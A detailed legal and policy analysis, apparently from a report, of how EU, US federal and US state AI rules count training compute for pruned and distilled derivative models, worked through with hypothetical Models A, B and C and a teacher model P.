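The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The criteria include parameter count, dataset size, training compute, and the kinds of input and output, as listed in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*. The Commission's 2026 FAQ adds that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive.

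As written, Article 51 classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk, whatever its compute. But the Commission says in its FAQ that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the systemic-risk duties unless it has designated the model. In practice, then, the provider of a distilled model whose total compute is below that threshold does not have to meet these duties until the Commission designates the model.

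A designated model's provider takes on the duties when the Commission informs it of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider crossed 10^25 and failed to notify, the Commission can designate its model too, but the duties date back to when the model met the condition. The Act also allows a fine of up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

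The standard for designation is high, and it changes with the technology because the Commission does not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level. A student model that comes close to last year's best model may therefore still be well behind this year's. A widely used derivative could qualify through its impact instead.

Designation would work for Model B, whose developer is clearly a provider. It is less certain to work for outsiders who make models like A or C. Designation imposes duties on a model's provider, and these developers normally are not providers. The Commission would first have to show that the modification changed the model significantly. It might be able to show this for C if training on P's text had greatly improved the base, even though the training used little compute.

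### From the 2025 draft to 2026

The Commission consulted the public on a draft of the guidelines in April and May 2025 and changed two points that affect derivatives. One was the threshold for general-purpose models, which the draft put at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final figure, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission explains the increase in a footnote to the final guidelines. Several of its example models were below 10^23 FLOP, but universities and research non-profits had trained them only for research, so they did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

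The other change is that a provider's own modifications remain part of the original model under the final text. Under the draft, as Orrick describes, they could create a new one. A company that prunes its own models therefore no longer has to decide which versions need a separate assessment. The change also created the uncertainty about Model B, because a provider with a large family of models now has to know which models count as part of it.

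The Commission does not appear to have altered the annex in 2026. Its page still dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025 and mentions no revision. The 2026 FAQ repeats the one-third test and the rule on non-public synthetic data. It also clarifies the exclusion for teachers, describing the "parent model" as the model that generates the synthetic data. This confirms that C's developer can leave out P's training even though the developer used only P's text. The FAQ does not address probabilities for human-written text.

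LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by MLex, that made a review of the compute threshold a priority for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. If the Commission keeps to that plan, providers of capable models below the threshold will have to rely on the general criteria in Annex XIII for some time.

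The AI Office has begun enforcement with requests for information, and sent the first formal ones in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither group focused on how providers count compute.

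Much of the interpretation may happen in private. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, using its formal powers when discussion is not enough. A provider could settle the status of a model like B in such a discussion without other developers learning the answer.

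The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. No official list appears to be public yet. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that explains how to submit notifications, names no model that a provider has notified or the Commission has designated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any derivative has been notified or designated, or whether the Commission has taken a position on a teacher's probabilities.

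## How US federal rules counted derivatives

Between October 2023 and January 2025, the US executive branch put a threshold of 10^26 operations into three instruments: an executive order, a proposed reporting rule and an export control. Each attached the number to something different, which affects derivatives more than the number itself does. If an outsider makes Models A and B, the results are:

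| Instrument | What had to exceed 10^26 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Computing power used to train the model | Unclear; over if P's training counts | Very probably under |
| Proposed Commerce rule (2024) | Operations in a training run | Under | Under |
| Export control on model weights (2025) | Operations used to train a model with unpublished weights | Probably over if P's weights are unpublished; exempt if they are public | Under |

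A rule can expressly exclude a derivative, as the EU guidelines exclude a teacher's training, or it can leave the derivative unmentioned. A developer can rely on an express exclusion. If the rule doesn't mention derivatives, whether it covers them depends on its general wording, which the agency may later interpret against the developer.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has two definitions of the models it covers.

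The general definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are trained on broad data, work in many contexts and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. It contains no compute figure. Models A and B both have enough parameters, so their status would depend on their abilities. A version of P pruned to 8 billion parameters would fall outside the definition however capable it was.

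The other definition covered the models companies had to report. The order directed the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and, until it did, to require reports on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations. The clause does not mention fine-tuning, pruning or distillation.

For Model A, the result depends on what "trained using" means. If it covers all the computation that produced A's weights, the total is about 1.2 × 10^26 and A's developer had to report it. If it covers only the run that turned P into A, the total is at most 1.0 × 10^24, about a hundredth of the threshold. The wording slightly favours the larger total, because it describes the model's training without limiting it to one run or one company. But the clause doesn't require a developer to find out how much compute another company used.

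Model B is easier to classify. It has none of P's weights, and its total is only 2.6 × 10^25 operations even when P's inference is counted. It exceeds 10^26 only if the computation used to train P also counts as training B, which stretches the ordinary meaning of the words.

Another clause directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. The provisional test was again 10^26 operations, plus training on a cluster in one data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. About 800 H100s running at half their top speed could retrain Model A and run P as its teacher in a month. The cloud company would see that month's work but would have no record of P's training unless P's developer had also been its customer.

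Companies submitted information under the order. According to Commerce in the Federal Register (2024), its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The answers are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerned a derivative. Probably few did, because in September 2024 BIS believed that the threshold was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use". Few, if any, parent models had therefore been trained with enough compute to put a pruned model over it.

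President Trump revoked the order by another executive order on 20 January 2025.

### The proposed reporting rule

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed replacing the one-off survey with quarterly reporting. A company would have to notify BIS if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS would then send questions about the company's work on dual-use foundation models, its protection of their weights and its safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

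BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power" and gave examples from both pre-training and fine-tuning. BIS didn't name pruning or distillation in the definition, but it is broad enough to include retraining a pruned model or training a student on a teacher's outputs. Most of these runs would not reach the proposed threshold, however. Even with P's inference included, Model A's run takes about 1% of 10^26 operations and Model B's about 26%.

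A 100-billion-parameter student with P as its teacher would need about 38 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations even if P's inference counted, and about 167 trillion if it didn't.

The proposal did not specify where one training run ends and the next begins. Suppose a company pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and immediately continued with 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. BIS could have treated this as one run above the threshold or two below it. It would have been much harder to treat P's training and A's as one run, because another company pruned P later.

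BIS's assessment of the cost to business also suggests that it meant to count only a company's own computation. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses because they rarely have access to that much computing power. But a small business could afford to make Model A. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, the run would cost about $700,000, including the use of P as teacher. If P's training had counted towards A's total, BIS could not have assumed that only large companies would have to report.

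P's own developer might still have had to tell BIS about A and B. Training P would require a notification, and BIS would then ask about ongoing and planned work on any dual-use foundation model. However, BIS would ask only after a notification. If the company pruned P a year later and had no other large run under way or planned, it could truthfully report no "applicable activities" that quarter.

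In the proposal, BIS also counted a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations, as the 6PD formula does, although chips often perform them in one step. If BIS had counted them as one operation, P's total would have been 6 × 10^25, and even P would have been below the threshold.

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal, so no company had to file a quarterly report under the proposal.

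### The export control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS published an export rule, known as the AI diffusion rule, mainly to control where advanced chips could go. The rule also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, with some exceptions. BIS would normally have refused licences for users headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed partners. The law firm Perkins Coie describes the threshold as more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later training such as fine-tuning but excludes the collection and curation of training data, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025).

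If P is closed, Model A was probably covered. Its weights are P's surviving weights after further training, so adding the two runs gives 1.2 × 10^26. A note in the rule, reproduced in AGORA's archived copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), supports this. The note concerns weights that developers abroad produce using controlled chips, and under it controlled weights include those modified by "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". Quantisation may involve no training, so a quantised model could only be covered because of the computation used to train the original. Pruning is a similar way to shrink a model and could reasonably count as one of the "other techniques".

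Model B fits the note less well because its developer did not modify P's weights. The exclusion for collecting data might also cover text that a teacher model generates for a student, although generating text is not obviously the same as collecting it. B's total would be well below 10^26 either way. Even if P had generated all 10 trillion of B's training tokens and the compute used to generate them counted, the total would be only 2.6 × 10^25.

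#### Open weights

BIS expressly excluded models with published weights. The exclusion could also cover a closed model made by further training one of these, if the additional training stayed within limits that Perkins Coie gives as 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25% of the total.

If P were open, a closed version of Model A would be far below both figures, because its additional training takes less than 1% of the operations used to train P, even counting teacher inference. Its developer would need to retrain it on about 100 times as much text to reach 2.5 × 10^25 operations, not counting teacher inference. Whether the pruned model needed an export licence could therefore depend on whether P's developer had published P.

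These limits make sense only for a model that inherits weights. If B counted as "derived" from an open P through distillation, its 2.6 × 10^25 operations, which include P's inference, would slightly exceed the lower limit. But a model trained from scratch with the same compute would be well below the general threshold.

BIS also exempted closed models whose training took fewer operations than someone would need to train a model as capable as the best published one, a limit that would rise as published models improved. Capability would be compared using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and a developer could ask BIS to confirm the result. Distillation makes the limit harder to determine, because a developer who already has a good teacher model needs far fewer operations than one without.

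#### Data centres and access to the teacher

The rule imposed separate conditions on companies that wanted BIS's advance approval to receive advanced chips at data centres abroad. Without further permission, these companies could not train a 4E091 model outside the listed countries. They could fine-tune one using no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For P, the limit would be 3 × 10^25 operations. Retraining Model A would use less than 1% of P's training compute, so it would qualify if BIS treated retraining after pruning as fine-tuning.

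The companies could also offer access to models through APIs, which is all Model C's developer needs to obtain training text from P. To protect against theft, the conditions required a company to restrict access to a narrow, secured API if someone could extract a model's weights through an interface in six months or less.

But training a student requires transferring far less data than copying the weights. P's weights take up about 2 terabytes, so extracting them in six months would require a rate of about 127 kilobytes per second. The 8 billion tokens used to tune Model C take up about 32 gigabytes at four bytes each, and an interface running just below that rate could deliver them in about three days.

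#### Withdrawal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had 120 days to comply with most of it (BIS, 2025). In May 2025, shortly before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so exporters never had to obtain licences for model weights under it. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS planned to complete the rescission with a notice in the Federal Register and to issue a replacement later. AGORA now lists the rule as defunct.

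### The federal position in late 2026

The government no longer enforces any of these three thresholds. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, uses a capability test instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classified benchmarking process for determining whether a system's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The order gave officials until 1 August 2026 to define the term. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold after consulting other officials, according to the order's text in the Federal Register.

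Under this test, Models A and B would be covered if they performed well enough, regardless of how much computation went into P, so the government would not need to decide whether P's training counts. A pruned model that had lost P's cyber abilities could fall outside the definition. But developers can't calculate the result in advance, as they can with training compute, and it is hard to predict because the benchmarks are classified. They can ask the government to assess a model during development.

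The framework encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days. Because the framework is voluntary, an outsider who pruned or distilled P could decline to take part.

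Export controls can still affect derivatives. In separate guidance, BIS warns that Americans may need authorisation to support AI training for companies headquartered in China. It describes training as feeding large amounts of data into a model and using optimisation to improve its performance, which would fit retraining A or training B. The warning concerns who the customer is and how the model will be used.

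Congress could bring back a compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July 2026, would set it at 10^26 operations, the same as the California and New York statutes. For derivatives, the bill's definition of training compute will matter more than the number, because A and B exceed 10^26 only if P's training compute counts toward theirs.

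## How US state laws define a covered derivative

State legislators have dealt with derivatives more explicitly than federal officials did. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, named distillation. California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act of 2026 count both the compute used to train the model that the developer started from and the compute used for later changes. None of these texts covers all three invented models.

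| Text | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not a covered model, but probably a "covered model derivative" for which P's developer is responsible | Not covered | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Not covered | Covered if its capabilities are close enough to P's | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Covered, but an outsider who makes it probably has no duties | Not covered | Not covered |

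All four texts put the duties on a developer, a term they define separately. A model can therefore be covered without anyone having duties because of it.

### California's vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have covered a model fine-tuned from a covered one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the operations threshold for fine-tuning was harder to meet than the cost threshold.

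Model A is far below the threshold. Even if retraining after pruning counts as fine-tuning, A's developer would have to retrain it on about 50 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 125 times as many as it used. This estimate excludes the compute for running P as the teacher.

The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", which included modified copies of a covered model. A pruned copy of P would probably have qualified. P's developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither P nor its derivatives caused critical harm, even if someone else had made the derivatives. Making such a copy did not make a person a developer under the bill.

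SB 1047 would not have covered models B or C. They contain none of P's weights, so they are not copies or fine-tuned versions of P. B, C and C's base model each use far fewer than 10^26 operations in their own training.

### New York's distillation clause

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes designed the RAISE Act to avoid the missteps of SB 1047, according to The Decoder's *New York may soon require AI giants to publish safety protocols*. Their bill covered some derivatives in their own right rather than holding companies liable for models that others later modified.

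The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model with a compute cost above $5 million also qualified if its developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model above those limits.

Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill* (2025) reports that Bores wrote a first draft in August 2024 and a second in December, and asked the major AI developers for comments on both. The New York State Senate's first print, in March 2025, already included the distillation clause, but the clause had no minimum cost in that version or in the first revision. The second revision added the $5 million minimum, and both houses passed that text three days later. The dates below come from Open States, a site that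 tracks bills.

| Version | Is a distilled model a frontier model? | Use of the $5 million figure | What "compute cost" includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March and 3 June 2025 | Yes, at any cost | A large developer must have trained at least one frontier model costing more | Compute used in training |
| 9 June 2025, passed on 12 June | Yes, above $5 million | A distilled model must cost more | Compute used in the final training run |
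| 2026 amendment | Not for that reason | None | Term not used |

In the earlier versions, the $5 million figure was part of the definition of a "large developer", which had most of the duties. Once a company qualified, every model it distilled from a frontier model counted, even if training it cost a few hundred dollars. The final version removed duties for these cheap models, so the change mainly benefited large companies.

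A reader commenting on Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a clause-by-clause commentary, thought the floor protected a different group. The reader argued that without it, the Act might apply to a hedge fund that had spent $100 million training specialised models if an intern there then distilled a very large open model for a couple of hundred dollars. But every version of the Act counted only spending on frontier models toward the $100 million, so the fund's spending would not have counted unless its specialised models were frontier models.

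The 2025 bill contains no legislative findings and no explanation of why it covers distillation. The clause would have prevented a company from avoiding the Act by releasing a close imitation of its frontier model that took less compute to train.

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected that a developer of open models would have to assess and reduce the risks of every smaller model distilled from its own, which it called impossible. The final text was narrower and gave large developers duties for the frontier models they deployed, but not for models that others distilled from them. However, a large developer's safety protocol had to describe how it tested whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer would therefore have had to consider distillation by others in general, but not to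 examine each resulting model.

### What counted as distillation

The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model learns to match target outputs. The definition covers training on either the larger model's probabilities or its finished text, so it could apply to all three invented models. A developer using on-policy distillation might argue that its method is closer to reinforcement learning, since the smaller model writes the training text.

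Two requirements narrowed the definition. The teacher had to be larger than the student, so Alibaba's use of a 32-billion-parameter model to help train a 235-billion-parameter one would not have counted. The teacher also had to exceed the 10^26 and $100 million thresholds itself, so a student of Model B would not have been covered through B, which was a frontier model only under the distillation clause.

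The requirement of similar capabilities is harder to apply. The Act named no tests and did not specify how closely the student's capabilities had to match the teacher's. Model B's developer could calculate the cost before training but could not know how capable B would be. The clause therefore lacked part of the advantage of a compute threshold, which is that developers can tell before training whether a model is covered.

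Zvi asked o3-pro, an OpenAI model, how many distilled models had cost over $5 million. Its answer in mid-2025 was probably none, even without the capability requirement, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception. It predicted that about six companies that didn't train frontier models would pass $5 million by 2029. These are weak evidence because they are a chatbot's guesses about costs that companies rarely publish.

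### Applying the $5 million floor

At $100 million for 10^26 operations, the ratio of the two figures in the Act's main definition, the costs are:

| | Training the final model | Including the cost of running P |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $240,000 | about $1 million |
| Model B | $6 million | $26 million |
| Model C | about $1,400 | about $17,000 |

Training P costs $120 million at this price, so P is a frontier model and the clause can apply to its students. Of models A, B and C, only B exceeds the floor. Even if the cost of training C's base model were included, C's total would be only about $2.7 million.

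The Act did not specify whether the "final training run" included running the teacher. If the teacher supplies probabilities while the student trains, the teacher's computation looks like part of the run. If the developer computed and stored the probabilities earlier, it could argue that only the student's training counts.

This could matter for B because the Act used the price of cloud computing at the start of each model's training. Suppose the price fell by a quarter between P's training and B's. Training B would then cost $4.5 million, which is below the floor, and B would be covered only if the cost of running P also counted, which would bring the total to $19.5 million. If the price had already been that low when P's training began, P would have cost only $90 million and would not have been a frontier model, so the clause could not have applied to B.

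Model A also falls outside the main definition. Even if A's training includes P's 1.2 × 10^26 operations, its compute cost includes only the final run, the retraining after pruning, which costs far less than $100 million. The clause therefore covered the model trained only on P's outputs but not the one made from P's weights and retrained on its outputs.

Even for a covered model, only a large developer had duties. The final version defined a large developer as a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. An outsider that made only Model B would have spent at most $26 million, so it would have had no duties. It would have had to make four such models to pass $100 million, or 17 if the cost of running P didn't count.

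P's developer would already have qualified through P. Before deploying B, the developer would have had to write and publish a safety protocol for B, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not have deployed B if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

### What the 2026 amendment removed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In her approval message, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), she and Bores agreed on a text that was largely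 California's but kept several of New York's provisions.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) removed the distillation clause. It repeals and replaces the whole original article, and the new definitions mention neither distillation nor compute cost. The governor's published objection is general and doesn't explain why the clause was removed. The most likely reason is that California's law had no equivalent.

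Some published summaries still include the clause. *New York's RAISE Act* (Eden, 2026) combines the amended law's $500 million revenue test with the old $5 million distillation floor. The National Law Review also describes distilled models as covered after the amendment. Both date from before the legislature finished the amendment, and they appear to have attached the new revenue test to the old definition of a frontier model. Anyone relying on them would wrongly conclude that B is covered.

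Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment moved the law's start date to 1 January 2027. The original Act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after it became law, so the distillation clause may technically have been in force for about eight days.

### Counting earlier training

The amended RAISE Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 counts later work the same way. The two laws also use the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law, however,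 applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Under this wording, a company that follows pre-training with reinforcement learning has to add the compute figures for the two stages. The proposed federal reporting rule left this unclear.

Model A is over the threshold. Removing 90% of the parameters of P, the preceding foundation model, and retraining the rest is a material modification by any ordinary meaning, so P's training compute counts toward A's total of about 1.2 × 10^26. A developer would struggle to argue that only a tenth of P's training counts, because the law includes computing for "the original training run", with no reduction for weights deleted later.

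The definition also sets no minimum model size. If P's developer pruned P to 3 billion parameters, the result would still be a frontier model, even if it had lost most of P's abilities.

Model B has no preceding foundation model, because its developer starts from random weights. Its total is at most 2.6 × 10^25, so it is not a frontier model even if P's own developer makes it. If the developer started B from a pruned copy of P, B's total would include P's training compute and B would be a frontier model. Model C's preceding model is the open base, not P, so C's total is about 2.7 × 10^24.

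### When an outsider prunes P

The rule for adding up compute applies even when the preceding foundation model belongs to someone else, so Model A is probably a frontier model no matter who prunes it. The outsider's duties depend on a different definition.

New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold. Counting P's inference, the outsider who makes A uses about 10^24 operations, which is 1% of the threshold. On the most natural reading, this person is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

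The office that will administer the law, within the state's Department of Financial Services, could still try to argue that the outsider "used" P's training by building on it. The definition of a developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, and these include the rule that counts earlier training.

This reading has two problems. Anyone who trains a frontier model already meets the first half of the definition, so the second half adds nothing unless it refers to the person's own computing. The reading would also make anyone who materially modified P a frontier developer, even if they used only a few dollars' worth of computing, because the amended law has no equivalent of SB 1047's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations or the original RAISE Act's threshold of $5 million. The office could settle the question by using its power to make rules under the law.

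The natural reading leaves a gap when two unrelated companies train the same model. If one uses 9 × 10^25 operations and the other continues training with another 2 × 10^25, the finished model is over the threshold, but neither company used enough computing to be a frontier developer.

Companies probably can't create this gap deliberately by dividing a project between them, because the law's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". P's developer therefore could not easily avoid its duties by having a partner or subsidiary do the pruning. It is harder to argue that a company that only downloads P's published weights is acting in concert with P's developer.

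A sale raises a similar problem. Under the original Act, someone who bought all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The amended definition of a developer has no such rule and covers people who train models, so a buyer that later prunes P could argue that it is still an outsider.

The same two questions apply to Illinois's SB 315, from 2026. The first is whether its definition of a covered model adds the compute used in earlier training to the compute used in later changes. If it does so in the same way and uses a threshold of 10^26, A is covered and B and C are not. The second is whether a developer must have used that much compute itself, which determines whether an outsider who prunes P has duties. Some summaries of New York's amendment are misleading, so both answers should come from the bill's text.

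### Which duties apply to each model

Unlike the outsider, P's developer is a frontier developer for both models, because it used more than 10^26 operations on P and its work on A adds to that total. Some duties apply to every frontier developer, while others apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

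The next table shows how New York's amended law applies if P's developer makes both A and B.

| Duty | Who has it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report when releasing the model | Every frontier developer | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | Yes | No |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | No |
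| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Only above $500 million | Yes | No |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Only above $500 million | Yes | No |
| Send the state regular summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | Only above $500 million | Yes, if the company uses A internally | No, but using P as B's teacher is internal use of P |
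| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the office's costs | Only above $500 million | Already required because of P | Not required because of B |

Model C creates no duties under the amended law, even if P's developer makes it.

The extra work for Model A may be modest. The basic transparency report covers details such as release date, supported languages and intended uses, which a developer can include in the model card it already publishes. A large developer also has to explain in its framework how it decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. It has some freedom in setting the criteria, but would struggle to describe the removal of 90% of a model as a minor change.

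A developer's revenue affects enforcement as well as its duties. New York's main penalty clause allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only against large frontier developers. A company with less revenue that had trained P would still have to publish a transparency report for A and report incidents, but the clause provides no fine for failing to do so.

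A company could also keep P private and release only Model B. The amended law defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, so P would not need a transparency report. Model B would not need one either, because it isn't a frontier model. A large developer's published framework would still have to cover its internal use of P, but the developer would send its regular summaries of the risks to the state in confidence.

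The original Act would probably have treated P differently. Its definition of "deploy" included using a model, with exceptions for training or evaluating it. Using P to teach B arguably fell outside those exceptions, so P's developer would have had to publish a safety protocol for P before starting. B would have needed one too if its capabilities were close enough to P's.

The amendment also affects distillation without permission from the teacher model's developer. Under the original Act, "unauthorized use of a frontier model" was a reportable incident if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. If an outsider had secretly collected P's outputs to train a dangerous student, P's developer might have had to report it. The amended law replaces this with a narrower category: unauthorised access to, or theft or modification of, the model's weights that results in death or injury.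 Collecting outputs through an API doesn't involve the weights, so it falls outside this category.

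## Does it matter if a threshold misses derivatives?

Missing derivatives could matter because a derivative can keep much of its teacher's ability. Some of that ability may be dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer systems or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. If a rule counts only the compute used in the small run that produced the derivative, the developer can release the derivative without the safety tests the rule requires for large models.

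The legal part of this argument mostly holds for outsiders. An outsider would normally have no duties for Models A or C. They would have to test Model B for systemic risks only in the EU, and only if the compute used to run the teacher counts. How much this matters depends on which abilities and safeguards a derivative keeps, and on what regulators already know about its teacher.

### The unreleased teacher

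A company could also use the gap deliberately. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never puts it on the market, and sells only a student whose own training stays below it. They call the hidden teacher an "Incognito" model. Whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators verify reported compute and whether they look for unreleased models.

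Suppose P's developer keeps P private and sells Model B. In New York, a company with revenue above $500 million couldn't lawfully hide P from the state, because it would have to report on the risks of using P internally. A company with less revenue wouldn't have to make that report. Neither company would have to publish a transparency report on either model.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar techniques can produce a model of comparable ability with as little as a tenth of the compute. That saving looks too large to be typical. Much of their evidence is that distilled models are smaller than the models they learned from, which does not show that the two are equally capable. In the one set of results they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 40% of the compute.

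Even the smaller saving would put a student that matched P below the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Training the student would take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a 2.5-fold saving and 1.2 × 10^25 with a tenfold saving. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### Compute as a guide to capability

Epoch AI makes a broader criticism in an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training used 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now also rely on methods that add more capability per operation or use compute that isn't usually counted.

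Reasoning training can improve a model substantially with relatively little extra training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its highest setting. By one estimate, the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although it is not certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. o1 also used more compute for each answer. A simple sum of training operations counts the extra training the same as an equal amount of pre-training.

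With distillation, the count may leave out most of the relevant compute. DistilBERT, a distilled version of Google's early language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training compute. Synthetic data can also include whole practice environments as well as text. The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate environments with tasks, tools and marking criteria. Many developers also train reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and rules rarely count the compute used to train them.

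The article says that current policies typically count only the compute from the student's training run. That is true of B and C under the state laws, but the EU guidelines also count the compute used to produce non-public synthetic data and inherited weights. Google also has an interest in the debate, because it trains models large enough to fall under compute thresholds.

The underlying criticism is sound. Counting more compute would only partly address it, because equally good teacher models can take very different amounts of compute to train.

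### How much ability a derivative keeps

*UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tests pruned, quantised and distilled versions of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on more than 40 datasets. All its distilled models also inherited weights from the teacher, so they resemble Model A more than Model B. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of the parent's score.

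| Derivative | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, half the layers removed, then distilled | 92 | 47 | 49 | 86 |
| Llama, layers narrowed, then distilled | 95 | 61 | 45 | 84 |
| Qwen, reduced by 43% and distilled | 92 | 57 | 91 | 72 |
| Llama, half the weights set to zero | 84 | 40 | 73 | 101 |
| Qwen, half the weights set to zero | 90 | 79 | 84 | 77 |

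The derivatives kept most of their parents' scores on multiple-choice questions about facts and everyday situations, but lost much more on multi-step mathematics and science problems. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned their methods to the popular knowledge tests, which would make the losses elsewhere easy to overlook.

But a developer can influence which abilities a derivative keeps. A pruned Llama scored 55% on school arithmetic when researchers used mathematics and science problems to choose which weights to remove, compared with 36.9% when they used general web text. Training on a teacher model's reasoning can have a larger effect. On the AIME mathematics competition, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter student scored about nine-tenths as high as R1. A derivative may therefore lose reasoning ability by default, but keep much of it if its developer makes that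 a priority.

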